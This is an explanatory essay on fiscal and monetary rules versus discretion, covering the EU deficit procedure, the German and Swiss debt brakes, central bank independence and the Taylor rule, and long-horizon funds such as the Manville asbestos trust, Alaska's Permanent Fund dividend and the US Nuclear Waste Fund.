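Since a reform in 2024, the EU has relied more on a spending path for each country. The 3 percent deficit ceiling remains, and ten countries, including France and Italy, were in the excessive deficit procedure in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report prepared in accordance with Article 126(3)* (2026). Germany was not, although the Commission forecast a German deficit of 3.7 percent for 2026. An escape clause for defence let the Commission exclude the rise in military spending since 2021, about 0.8 percent of GDP, bringing the figure down to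 2.9. Germany itself planned a deficit of 4.2 percent. Subtracting the same 0.8 points would have left 3.4, although the plan may also have included more military spending. The Commission promised to look again in the autumn.

The European Fiscal Board, which advises the European Commission, has complained that the Commission uses too little judgment when it reviews national budget plans. Agence Europe (2026) reported in March that the board found the review "rather mechanical" and wanted more attention to the wider economy.

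### Watchdogs without a veto

Some countries have responded to self-interested enforcement by creating a fiscal council, an independent, non-partisan body that checks the government's forecasts and budgets and, in most cases, its compliance with fiscal rules. Alonso and colleagues counted 54 councils at the end of 2024, more than double the number in 2010. Fewer than 40 percent of countries with fiscal rules have a council that monitors compliance. Most councils can only publish their findings, and only a few produce forecasts that the government must use in its budget. Councils influence governments by making it embarrassing to overspend or rely on overly optimistic forecasts.

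Charles Wyplosz has argued that an autonomous fiscal council is better than a numerical rule, because its members can use everything they know about current conditions and do not have to win elections. Other economists see councils as a support for rules. The evidence that Eichengreen and Gupta review fits this view better, if only because almost no council has the power that Wyplosz's version would need. Studies link councils to more accurate forecasts and better compliance with rules, especially when the councils are independent and have had time to build a reputation.

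Fiscal councils are at least willing to criticise their governments. The EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026) reports a survey in which just over a quarter of the EU's councils thought their own country was likely to keep fully to its 2026 spending path.

### Germany's debt brake

In 2009, Germany added a stricter rule, the debt brake, to its constitution. It limited the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35 percent of GDP and eventually allowed the states none. The rule permits more borrowing in a slump and less in a boom. For example, if output is 2 percent below normal and each percent of lost output costs the federal budget 0.2 percent of GDP, the permitted deficit rises by 0.4 percentage points, to 0.75 percent. Parliament can also suspend the limit in an emergency if it adopts a repayment plan.

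Under the rule's emergency clause, parliament authorised more borrowing during the pandemic than the government used, and the government moved 60 billion euros of the unused authority into a climate fund for later years. The Federal Constitutional Court struck this down on 15 November 2023. It ruled that the government had not shown how the climate spending would address the pandemic emergency, and that it could not save one year's emergency borrowing for use in another. The government had to remove the money from its plans, and a year later the coalition broke up in a dispute over the budget.

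The rule had held, but the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens soon changed it by amending the constitution in March 2025 (Behringer and Endres, 2025). Under the new terms, described in *Reform der Schuldenbremse* (Dullien, 2026), the government may borrow without limit for defence spending above 1 percent of GDP and may borrow 500 billion euros over twelve years for infrastructure and climate protection. The states may together run a structural deficit of up to 0.35 percent of GDP. The adjustment for the business cycle and the emergency clause remain.

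The three parties passed the amendment in the outgoing parliament because they would not have had the required two-thirds majority in the newly elected one.

In *Lektionen für die Reform der Schuldenbremse*, which presents work by the German Council of Economic Experts, Schnitzer (2026) judged the earlier rule tighter than necessary, so the amendment was not simply a failure of discipline. But looser limits do not guarantee better spending. The environmental group WWF calculates in its *Bericht Zukunftsquote 2026* (2026) that the share of the federal budget going to what it regards as future-oriented purposes has risen by 1.7 percentage points since the amendment, to 23.1 percent. The group considers this increase modest given how much more the government can now borrow.

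Germany's Social Democrats want to loosen the debt brake further, while many Christian Democrats want to tighten it, according to Der Spiegel's *CDU Wirtschaftsrat mahnt Verschärfung der Schuldenbremse an*. The expert commission advising the coalition was also divided, and by July 2026 it reportedly planned to send the finance minister three separate proposals, according to n-tv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026). osna.fm's *Flexible Debt Brake Proposed as Germany Seeks Path to Fiscal Stability* describes one idea from the commission, a formula that allows a larger deficit when debt is low and a smaller one when it is high. This is close to the debt-dependent limit that Halac and Yared's theory recommends for governments facing persistent shocks.

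### Switzerland's debt brake

The Swiss rule is older and has changed less. Voters approved it in December 2001 with about 85 percent in favour, and it has applied to federal budgets since 2003. The formula sets a ceiling for spending:

spending ceiling = expected revenue × (trend GDP ÷ actual GDP)

Suppose revenue is 80 billion francs. If output is 2 percent below trend, the ratio is about 1.02, so the government may spend 81.6 billion and run a deficit of 1.6 billion. If output is 2 percent above trend, the government may spend only about 78.4 billion and must run a surplus. Over a whole cycle, the deficits and surpluses should roughly cancel out.

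Forecasts are often wrong, so the government recalculates the ceiling after the year ends, using actual revenue and output. It then credits or debits a *compensation account* with the difference between this ceiling and actual spending. If the account's deficit exceeds 6 percent of annual spending (4.8 billion francs on spending of 80 billion), the government has to remove the excess within three years. Ministries have usually spent less than budgeted, and the rule does not let the government use the resulting credits to plan extra spending. This helped reduce gross federal debt from about 130 billion francs in 2005 to 97 billion in 2019.

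The Swiss rule is also somewhat flexible. A majority of all members in each chamber can approve extraordinary spending outside the ceiling, as they did during the pandemic, and parliament later extended the repayment deadline for that spending to 2035. Parliament has been less willing to make exceptions for defence. In June 2024, the upper house rejected a 15-billion-franc fund for the army and Ukraine that would have bypassed the ceiling. A year later, the government proposed spending cuts to keep budgets from 2027 within the limit.

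### Courts, voters or thrift?

Court enforcement only partly explains these different outcomes, because a court can make a government follow a rule while it stands but has much less influence over whether the rule survives. In 2023, the German government obeyed a ruling that cost it 60 billion euros. But the ruling also gave politicians a stronger reason to change the constitution, since it closed off the easiest way around the limit. The Swiss rule has lasted even though Swiss courts cannot strike down federal laws.

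Public support better explains why some fiscal rules survive. Swiss politicians would need a majority of both voters and cantons to weaken the rule in their constitution. German politicians needed only two thirds of each chamber of parliament. Behringer and Endres, who work at an institute linked to the trade unions, found in a survey that Germans would probably welcome reforms that made room for public investment. Nobody asked voters whether they supported the EU's decision to spare France and Germany.

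The compensation account cannot explain the difference by itself, because Alonso and colleagues list both Germany and Switzerland among the few countries whose rules require governments to correct accumulated overshoots. Design may still matter more broadly. *Enforcement of EU Fiscal Rules*, by Larch, Jankovics and Busse, examines a 2012 agreement under which 22 EU countries promised to write automatic corrections into national law. Compliance was better where the correction mechanism was better designed, but also where government was more efficient, so their effects are hard to separate.

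The remaining possibility is that the Swiss were already thrifty and the rule only reflected this. An 85 percent vote for a debt limit suggests a dislike of debt, but any such dislike had not prevented federal debt from more than tripling between 1990 and 2003. That rise may have alarmed voters, leading them both to support the rule and to demand restraint, in which case debt would have fallen somewhat even without the formula.

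A thrifty government can also start borrowing more when its needs change. Estonia was one of the few countries to stay within its fiscal limits in 2020 and 2021. For 2026 it planned a deficit of about 4.5 percent of GDP, and the European Commission projected its defence spending at 4.6 percent of GDP, up from 2 percent in 2021. Switzerland has not had to rearm nearly as fast, so its debt brake has not yet come under the kind of pressure that led Germany to rewrite its own.

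## Why do central banks have fixed goals but not fixed formulas?

A government that limits its own borrowing usually has to enforce the limit too, but most countries divide responsibility for inflation. A law or treaty sets the goal, and a central bank decides every month or two what interest rate will meet it. Ministers cannot easily dismiss the bank's leaders. Debelle and Fischer (1994), in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, called this instrument independence and distinguished it from goal independence, in which the bank also chooses the goal.

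New Zealand was the first country to adopt a formal inflation target. A 1989 law made price stability the main task of its Reserve Bank, and the finance minister and the bank's governor then agreed to keep inflation between 0 and 2 percent. In Britain, the government also sets the target, which has been 2 percent since 2003, and the Bank of England sets the interest rate. In the United States, Congress has required the Federal Reserve (the Fed) since 1977 to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, but the Fed itself defined stable prices as 2 percent inflation in 2012. The European Central Bank also chose its own figure, under a treaty that mentions only price stability.

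A central bank that sets its own target can also change it. In 2020, the Fed announced that it would follow periods of inflation below 2 percent with periods moderately above it, and in 2025 it dropped that promise. Britain instead lets the Treasury take over interest rate decisions for a few months in extreme economic circumstances, though the Treasury has never used this power.

### A stern banker or a penalty

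Economists found two theoretical routes to this arrangement, and both can be explained with Barro and Gordon's model, in which a policymaker with discretion and a bias of k produces average inflation of λk and no average gain in output. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposed appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does.

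Suppose the banker puts a weight of b on output, where society's weight is λ. Average inflation falls to bk, but the banker also does less to cushion shocks, so a shock of ε moves output by ε/(1 + b). With λ = k = 1 and a shock variance of 2, society's loss is 1.5 under either a fixed rule or ordinary discretion. The best banker for that case has a b of about 0.41, which cuts the loss to 1.17. Compared with ordinary discretion, average inflation falls from 1 to 0.41 and the variance of output doubles from 0.5 to 1, which is still half the variance under the fixed rule. Rogoff showed that whenever there are shocks, the best banker cares less about output than society does but never ignores it.

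Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, kept the banker's preferences the same as society's and added a penalty of t for each point of inflation. Setting the derivative of the banker's loss to zero as before gives average inflation of λk − t. If t equals λk, average inflation is zero and the banker still responds to shocks as society would want. The loss in the example falls to 1, the same as under a rule that lists the right response to every shock, but nobody has to write the list. Whoever writes the contract must know how strong the temptation is, because the right penalty depends on k, but doesn't need to know how large the shocks are.

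McCallum objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that the contract only moves the problem from the central bank to the government, because a government that wants surprise inflation will not punish a banker for supplying it. Europe's finance ministers had the same difficulty enforcing deficit fines.

The experience of New Zealand and Britain partly supports him. New Zealand came closest to Walsh's contract, because its law let the government dismiss a governor who missed the target. When inflation rose above the target range in the mid-1990s, the governor, Don Brash, kept his job, and a new agreement in 1996 widened the range to 0–3 percent. In Britain, the governor has to write an open letter to the finance minister whenever inflation is more than a percentage point away from target. When inflation reached 11.1 percent in October 2022, letters were the only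 formal penalty. In practice, governments do something closer to Rogoff's remedy. They appoint people known to dislike inflation and give them long terms.

### When money stopped tracking spending

Both remedies leave the choice of interest rate to judgment. In the 1970s and 1980s, many central banks tried something closer to a formula by announcing yearly targets for the growth of the money supply. The idea rests on the identity MV = PY, where M is the quantity of money, V is its velocity (how often the average dollar is spent in a year), and PY is total spending on output. If velocity is predictable, a central bank can control spending by controlling the money supply, and over the long run it can control inflation too.

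In the United States, the velocity of M1 (roughly currency plus checking deposits) had risen fairly predictably for three decades, by about 3 percent a year, so money growth of 5 percent went with spending growth of about 8 percent. In October 1979, with inflation above 10 percent, the Fed under Paul Volcker began to target the money supply and let interest rates move freely.

Then, from 1981, banks throughout the country could pay interest on checking accounts, and households began using them to hold savings they did not plan to spend. Interest rates also fell, which made it cheaper to leave money idle. In 1986, M1 grew by more than 15 percent, against a target of 3 to 8 percent, while spending rose by only about 5 percent. Velocity therefore fell by about 9 percent. If the Fed had held M1 growth to 8 percent and velocity had fallen as much, total spending would have shrunk by nearly 2 percent.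 Velocity would probably have fallen less, since tighter policy would have kept interest rates higher, but nobody knew how much less. The Fed set no M1 target for 1987.

Fifty years earlier, Simons had named savings accounts as a weakness of a money rule. Britain had similar trouble. In 1980 the government planned for a broad measure of money to grow by 7 to 11 percent in the first year. It grew by about 18 percent, partly because the government had abolished a restraint on bank deposits. Britain was in a deep recession, and inflation fell from 18 percent in 1980 to under 5 percent in 1983, even though policy looked far too loose when judged by money growth.

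Money growth swung more widely after 1979 than before, and Friedman argued that the Fed had therefore never given his rule a fair trial. But as interest rates approached 20 percent, the targets let officials tell furious builders and farmers that the Fed controlled the money supply and the market set the rate. US inflation fell from 13.5 percent in 1980 to about 3 percent in 1983. The formula was poor, but it may have helped officials through a few years when open discretion would have been hard to defend.

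The longest-running success with money targets also came from using them loosely. Germany's Bundesbank announced a target every year from 1975 to 1998, missed it about half the time, and kept inflation low. *What Does the Bundesbank Target?* (Bernanke and Mihov, 1997) found that the bank's interest rates responded mainly to expected inflation and hardly at all to expected money growth.

### The Taylor rule in 2009 and 2022

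The Stanford economist John Taylor avoided the problem of velocity by writing a formula for the interest rate itself. His rule, from *Discretion versus Policy Rules in Practice* (1993), is

i = r* + π + 0.5(π − π*) + 0.5(output gap)

Here i is the central bank's interest rate, π is inflation over the past year and π* is the inflation target. The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain, and r* is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Taylor set both r* and π* at 2 percent. Inflation appears twice in the formula, so a one-point rise in inflation raises the interest rate by 1.5 points. Borrowing therefore becomes more expensive even after adjusting for inflation, which slows spending.

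The rule closely matched the Fed's decisions from 1987 to 1992, though Taylor did not suggest that officials follow it mechanically. The table applies the rule to two harder years, using rounded figures and the GDP price index, the kind of measure Taylor used.

| | 2009 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, π | 0.6 | 7 |
| Output gap | −6 | 0 |
| r* + π | 2.6 | 9 |
| 0.5(π − 2) | −0.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.5(output gap) | −3 | 0 |
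| Prescribed rate, percent | −1.1 | 11.5 |
| The Fed's rate, percent | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 in January, 4.25 to 4.5 in December |

Many economists prefer a version of the Taylor rule that doubles the weight on the output gap, which gives a rate of −4.1 percent for 2009. A central bank cannot push its rate far below zero, because people can hold cash instead. In 2009, the Fed kept its rate near zero and bought bonds on a huge scale to lower long-term rates, but the Taylor rule doesn't specify how many bonds to buy.

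For 2022, the rate the formula prescribes depends heavily on the choice of inflation index. Consumer inflation excluding food and energy was about 5 percent, which lowers the prescribed rate from 11.5 to 8.5 percent. The Fed stopped raising rates at 5.25 to 5.5 percent in 2023, and by the end of that year inflation was below 3 percent and unemployment was still below 4 percent. A rate of 11.5 percent was probably far higher than the economy needed, since part of the inflation came from energy prices and broken supply chains, and the formula treats all inflation alike. But the same formula gave roughly 7 percent for 2021, when the Fed's rate was still near zero. Following it even halfway would have meant raising rates earlier, which might have prevented some of the inflation.

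Two of the rule's inputs, r* and the output gap, are estimates that nobody can check at the time. If r* is 0.5 instead of 2, as several estimates suggested after the financial crisis, every interest rate the rule prescribes drops by 1.5 points. The output gap is a bigger problem. In the 1970s, officials thought that the economy could produce much more than it could. Orphanides (2003), in *The Quest for Prosperity without Inflation*, put their figures into the Taylor rule and got interest rates close to those the Fed set. On this evidence, a Fed bound to the formula would also have let inflation rise in the 1970s.

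### A bill to put a formula in writing

Taylor still thought that Congress should push the Fed towards a stated rule. The US economy did well from the mid-1980s to about 2003, when interest rates were close to those his formula prescribed. He argued that the Fed then kept rates too low until 2005, which contributed to the housing boom. *Deviations from Rules-Based Policy and Their Effects* (Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, Papell and Prodan, 2014) found that the economy performed better when the Fed stayed near a rule. This is weaker evidence for Taylor's view than it seems, because a crisis both worsens the economy and gives officials a reason to abandon the formula.

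In November 2015, the House passed the Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization (FORM) Act by 241 votes to 185, but the Senate never passed it. Within two days of each interest-rate meeting, the Fed would have had to give Congress its own rule for how its rate would respond to named variables, and explain any difference between that rule and a reference rule with Taylor's numbers. GAO would have checked whether the Fed complied, and a failure would have led to an audit and a summons for the Fed's chair. The Fed could have departed from its rule when markets changed, if it explained why, so even the most serious attempt to legislate a formula fell short of a binding rule.

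Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, replied in a letter to congressional leaders that GAO reviews would bring political pressure into individual rate decisions. She also argued that a simple rule leaves out much of what officials know, and that following one since the crisis would have led to considerably higher unemployment. Her predecessor, Bernanke, disputed Taylor's account of the history in *The Taylor Rule: A Benchmark for Monetary Policy?* (2015). He showed that with a different inflation index and twice the weight on the output gap, the rule gives roughly the rates that the Fed chose in 2003–2005. This result clears the Fed of breaking the rule, but it also shows how easily officials could pick a version to suit decisions they had already made.

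Since 2017, the Fed has published the interest rates that several such rules prescribe in its twice-yearly report to Congress. It left them out in February 2022, when they were far above its actual rate, and restored them that June after complaints. The Fed may have had an innocent reason for the omission, but a legal duty to publish would have prohibited it.

### Does independence lower inflation?

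The case for trusting a central bank's judgment rests largely on the record of independent ones. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) scored 16 industrial countries on how free their central banks were from government and compared their inflation from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, with the most independent banks, averaged about 3 percent, while New Zealand and Spain, with the least independent, averaged about 8 percent. Independence showed no relation to unemployment, growth, or the variability of growth. The last result is somewhat at odds with Rogoff's argument, which implies that output should be less stable under a strict central banker.

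Sixteen countries is a small sample, and the laws may not have caused the difference in inflation. *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation* (Posen, 1993) argues that a strong financial industry opposed to inflation produces both low inflation and an independent bank to defend it. *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (Campillo and Miron, 1997) found that independence explained little after accounting for openness to trade, public debt and past inflation. Studies of fiscal rules have the same problem, because thrifty voters may account for both the rules and the smaller deficits.

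Legal independence can also mean little in practice. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) studied 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with low inflation only in industrial countries. In developing countries, turnover among central bank governors predicted inflation better than legal independence did.

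Newer datasets track changes in central bank laws across many countries. Romelli's *Trends in Central Bank Independence* (2024) covers 155 countries over a century. In *More Effective than We Thought* (2020), Garriga and Rodriguez used another of these datasets and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation across 118 developing countries, more strongly in the more democratic ones. In *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Revisited* (2010), Klomp and de Haan let the effect vary by country and found no general relationship. Inflation was falling almost everywhere in the 1990s while countries copied one another's reforms, so simple before-and-after comparisons overstate the laws' effect.

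Sudden events are more convincing evidence than averages. When the new British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997, bond prices soon implied that investors expected roughly half a percentage point less inflation over the long run. British attitudes to inflation and the City of London's influence had not changed that week. Evidence also comes from the opposite case, in which politicians interfere. In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2024) used records of presidents' contacts with Fed officials, especially Richard Nixon's before the 1972 election, and found that pressure for lower rates raised prices persistently without raising output. Together, the studies make it likely that insulating central banks from politics lowers inflation where governments respect that insulation, though probably by less than the 1993 comparison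 suggests.

### What the Supreme Court protected

In the United States, that respect has lately depended on the courts. Each of the Fed's seven governors serves a 14-year term, and the president may remove one only "for cause". No president had tried to do so in the Fed's 111-year history until August 2025, when Donald Trump announced that he was firing Lisa Cook, whose term runs to 2038. He cited an allegation that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, Cook had described two homes as her primary residence on mortgage documents. She denies fraud. Almazora (2026) reports in *Supreme Court blocks Trump's bid to fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook* that Cook believes the real reason was her refusal to vote for the interest-rate cuts Trump wanted.

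On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* that Cook could stay in office while her lawsuit continues. It ruled on the narrow ground that Trump had given her neither proper notice of the evidence nor a chance to answer it. But Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion went further, holding that courts can review a president's claim to have cause, that cause must meet a "substantial threshold", and that requiring cause for removal is constitutional. On the same day, however, the Court ended similar protection at most other independent agencies. Roberts began his opinion with the Revolutionary War, when Congress had printed so much money that it had to "tie its own hands" by giving that power to a bank.

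The opinion also explains why a weak standard for removing governors would do harm even if no president ever used it. Governors would vote knowing that any past misstep could get them removed. In Rogoff's terms, the stern banker would start to take the government's k into account when voting.

The Court did not decide whether Cook's alleged conduct amounts to cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority found the government's definition of cause too lenient and Cook's too strict, and left the term's full meaning for later. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* identifies two other open questions. One is whether a governor fired after a proper hearing could stay in office during the lawsuit. The other, raised by a footnote in the opinion, is whether the for-cause protection would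 survive if Congress gave the Fed new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy.

According to another footnote, nothing stops the president from "trying again" with proper notice, and he has. The White House wrote to Cook in August, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves ahead with efforts to fire Federal Reserve governor* (2026), and later set up a three-member committee to recommend whether there is cause to fire her. One member is Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser. Cook's lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made, and Cook declined in November to appear, as ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports. The hearing is now set for 14 December, according to EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026).

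Presidents can also influence the Fed in ways that a rule on removal does not prevent. In January 2026, Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, revealed a criminal investigation into the renovation of the Fed's buildings, which he said was a consequence of its interest rate decisions. Prosecutors dropped the investigation in April. Presidents can also wait for governors' terms to end. One term ends every two years, so a president who serves eight years can normally fill four of the seven seats without firing anyone, although the heads of the Fed's regional banks hold five of the twelve votes on interest rates.

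Brookings expects the five-justice majority to last. But Congress could still repeal the statutory protection by passing an ordinary law, whereas weakening the European Central Bank's independence would require a treaty change ratified by every member state.

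## What happens to funds that must pay or collect by formula for decades?

A fund that compensates people for an old exposure, or saves up to bury nuclear waste, has to set payments using forecasts that reach forty years ahead or more. A central bank can correct a bad interest rate within weeks, but by the time anyone notices a mistake in one of these forecasts, much of the fund's money may be gone. Asbestos trusts, Alaska's oil dividend and nuclear clean-up funds have all run long enough for their forecasts to go badly wrong, and their managers had very different powers to respond.

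### One claim on the Manville trust

Asbestos diseases usually appear decades after a worker breathes the fibres, so a company that once sold asbestos cannot know how many people will sue it. Section 524(g) of the US Bankruptcy Code, which Congress added in 1994, lets such a company hand assets to a trust and stay in business. A court order then sends all present and future claimants to the trust instead of the company. GAO's *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011) counted 60 trusts, which had paid about 3.3 million claims worth $17.5 billion by the end of 2010.

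Each trust has a schedule of values for different diseases and pays a fraction of them:

payment = scheduled value × payment percentage

Trustees choose what percentage of each claim to pay so that the money will last. Roughly, they divide the trust's assets and expected earnings by the total value of the claims they expect. A trust with $2 billion to spend and $20 billion in expected claims can pay 10 percent, and if the forecast of claims doubles, it can pay 5 percent. GAO found percentages ranging from 1.1 to 100, with a median of 25.

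Congress modelled the law on a trust that Johns Manville, a dominant asbestos producer, had set up in 1988 with about $2 billion. The trust's planners expected 83,000 to 100,000 claims over its lifetime and meant to pay them in full. More than 100,000 arrived within a year. By 1990 the trust could not meet its obligations, and courts stopped nearly all payments until new rules took effect in 1995. Lederer, the trust's chief financial officer, described the later changes to the Senate in *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act* (2005).

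The table covers a claim for mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within two years of diagnosis. The first row applies the 1995 value to the original promise because the trust had no schedule of values at the start. The 2013 figures come from a list of trust values in the records of the Pennsylvania General Assembly (2013), and the 2024 figures come from Mesothelioma Hope's *Johns Manville*, a commercial page for claimants.

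| Rules in force | Scheduled value | Payment percentage | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, 1988 | $200,000 | 100 | $200,000 |
| 1995 | $200,000 | 10 | $20,000 |
| June 2001 | $200,000 | 5 | $10,000 |
| Late 2002 | $350,000 | 5 | $17,500 |
| 2013 | $350,000 | 7.5 | $26,250 |
| 2024 | $350,000 | 5.1 | $17,850 |

Prices roughly doubled between 1995 and 2024, so the latest payment buys less than half of what the 1995 payment did.

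The forecasters predicted cancer better than they predicted who would file claims. In 1983, Alexander Walker projected about 45,000 claims by 2009, but warned that the total could pass 600,000 if many people with only slight x-ray changes filed. Many of them did, and the trust received about 573,000 non-cancer claims.

The trust's own rules encouraged non-cancer claims. The 1995 schedule made it quick to claim for minor conditions, and it valued the most serious non-cancer condition at about a quarter of a mesothelioma claim. By late 2001, preliminary research suggested that courts and other trusts were valuing that condition at a thirteenth or less. Weinstein and Lifland, the judges who approved the next revision, reported in *In Re Joint East. & South. Dist. Asbestos Litig* (2002) that cancer patients' share of payments had fallen from about 44 percent to 24 percent. The revision raised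 the value of mesothelioma claims and required more evidence for many others. Non-cancer filings then fell sharply. By 2005 they were 163 percent above the trust's 1993 forecast but 22 percent below its 2001 forecast, so the trust had gone from underestimating filings to overestimating them.

The payment percentage has kept the trust running. By 2026 the trust had paid more than $5 billion to over a million claimants, according to Motley Rice, a law firm that represents such claimants. The percentage has been less successful at treating claimants alike. People already paid kept their money, so each cut fell entirely on those who claimed later, often only because their disease took longer to develop. Later claimants can also benefit from increases. The Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust's *Payment Percentage Adjustment* (2015) announced a rise from 6.5 to 7.7 percent.

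Trustees have discretion over the percentage of each claim that is paid, but to change it they generally need the consent of a committee for present claimants and a representative of future ones, whose interests conflict. Lawyers for both sides contested the cut that Manville's trustees made in 2001, but the two sides then accepted it as an interim measure. Governments cannot use the money to balance their budgets.

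### How well do the trusts screen claims?

Every false claim a trust accepts leaves less money for other claimants. GAO found that 50 of the 52 sets of trust procedures it reviewed provided for audits of claims, and officials at all 11 trusts it interviewed described quality checks. One trust had sent a sample of x-rays to an independent doctor and reported that all the randomly selected claims had enough supporting evidence. But GAO relied here on what the trusts told it, and it noted that no court or federal agency supervises how they operate.

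Lawyers for companies that are still being sued think the checks are weak. Shelley, Cohn and Arnold (2008) describe a lawsuit against the tobacco company Lorillard in which the claims filed with several trusts contained contradictory accounts of where the victim had been exposed to asbestos. Bates White, an economic consultancy, found that a mesothelioma patient often needs to show only minimal exposure to a company's products. Defendants want trusts to disclose more about individual claims, partly to catch fraud and partly because trust payments can reduce what they owe.

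Trusts and claimants' lawyers reply that defendants can already get the records by subpoena and that wider disclosure would expose private medical information. They also argue, fairly, that multiple claims can be legitimate, since a man who worked in shipyards for thirty years may have handled a dozen companies' products. Several states, starting with Ohio in 2012, have made plaintiffs disclose their trust claims when they sue.

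Nobody has published a reliable rate of false claims across the trusts. The best evidence that screening matters comes from the Manville trust, which began auditing x-rays in the mid-1990s and rejected or downgraded thousands of claims. Filings dropped, but after claimants challenged the audits in court and the trust settled in 1999, non-cancer filings rose sharply again. Some of the deterred claims were probably valid, but a trust that pays quickly on modest evidence should expect more claims than it forecasts.

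### Alaska's dividend

In 1976 Alaska's voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar income from oil and minerals into a Permanent Fund. According to the ballot summary, which Commonwealth North (2026) reproduces, the principal could be used only for income-producing investments, but the state could spend the income "unless otherwise provided by law". The legislature later passed a statute that pays residents a yearly dividend from that income.

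The statutory formula adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21 percent, and assigns half of that to dividends. If the fund earned $3 billion in each of the five years, dividends would total $1.575 billion. Using a five-year sum softens the effect of a bad market year. For more than three decades, the state paid roughly what its dividend law prescribed.

But the formula does not depend on the rest of the state's budget. Oil supplied most of Alaska's revenue, and its price fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016. That year the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, in line with the formula. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, and residents received $1,022 each. In 2017 the legislature set the amount itself. According to Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017), the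 formula would have paid about $2,350, the highest dividend in the state's history, during a budget crisis.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued over the veto. They argued that the phrase "unless otherwise provided by law" let the dividend statute send the money straight to residents without a yearly vote. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The state constitution generally forbids laws that reserve revenue for particular purposes, and the court held that the 1976 amendment made no exception for spending the fund's income. Dividends therefore need an appropriation, which the governor can veto. The case never put the fund's principal at risk because the constitution protects it, while only a statute set the dividend formula.

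In 2018 the legislature added a second formula, which limits the state's draw from the fund to 5 percent of the fund's average market value over the first five of the previous six fiscal years. An average of $80 billion would allow a draw of $4 billion. Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource* puts the draw at more than 66 percent of the state's general fund revenue, so the fund has done much of what voters wanted, which was to turn oil into lasting income.

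But the legislature did not repeal the dividend formula or decide how to divide the draw between dividends and public services, and it has argued about this almost every year since. The dividend was $992 in 2020 and $3,284 in 2022, when oil was expensive and an election was near. It fell to $1,000 in 2025, and the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists $1,200 for this year, including $200 for energy costs. Juneau Empire's *With bipartisan support, Alaska Senate panel again proposes new '75/25' PFD formula* reports a plan to give residents a fixed quarter of the draw, about $1,420 each at the time. Legislators might find this formula easier to keep, since the dividend would come out of the same sum that pays for schools and police, but they could still override it in any budget.

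The state can take the draw only from an account that holds the fund's past earnings, and the same account also covers topping up the principal to keep pace with inflation. If investments do poorly for some years, that account could run out while the fund as a whole is still worth tens of billions.

### Fifty billion dollars for nuclear waste

The US Nuclear Waste Fund has the opposite problem, because its money piles up and hardly anyone can spend it. In 1982 Congress decided that users of nuclear power should pay to dispose of the waste. From 1983, as Cawley (2009) explained for the Congressional Budget Office, utilities could be charged 0.1 cent per kilowatt-hour, or about $8 million a year for a large reactor. In return, the Department of Energy signed contracts to start removing spent fuel by 1998.

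The department was supposed to check every year that the fee matched the cost of the programme. The fee never changed, as Heritage Foundation's *DOE Can't Collect Fees for Not Managing Nuclear Waste* points out, and by 2014 inflation had cut its value by more than half. Setting a 1998 deadline was the more damaging error. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for the repository in 1987, but no repository was ready by the deadline, and the Obama administration stopped work on the site in 2010.

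State regulators and utilities then challenged the fee in court, arguing that no one should have to pay for a programme that did not exist. According to Power Magazine, the department replied that Yucca Mountain's cost was the closest available proxy for the cost of a site it had not chosen. Its next assessment ranged from a deficit of about $2 trillion to a surplus of nearly $5 trillion. In November 2013 a federal appeals court found that range too wide to be useful for judging the fee and ordered the department to propose a fee of zero. Collection stopped in May 2014. At the old rate of about $750 million a year, utilities would since have paid roughly $9 billion for disposal of the waste their reactors produced.

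The fund kept growing. It has taken in $62.9 billion, including interest, and spent $11.5 billion, of which $7.5 billion went on Yucca Mountain and related work, according to the Department of Energy's accounts. The balance is about $52 billion, the Center on Global Energy Policy (2026) reports. Interest adds well over $1 billion a year, while Congress lets the department withdraw $12 million, mainly for oversight and for guarding the empty site.

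Congress has to approve any spending from the fund, which holds government bonds rather than cash because the Treasury spent the fees on other things as they came in. If Congress voted $1 billion for a repository today, the Treasury would have to raise that sum through taxes or new borrowing. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Waste Fund* adds that interest on the bonds does not offset new spending under the budget rules, because it is only a transfer within the government. A repository therefore competes for money with every other programme, as it would if utilities had never paid in.

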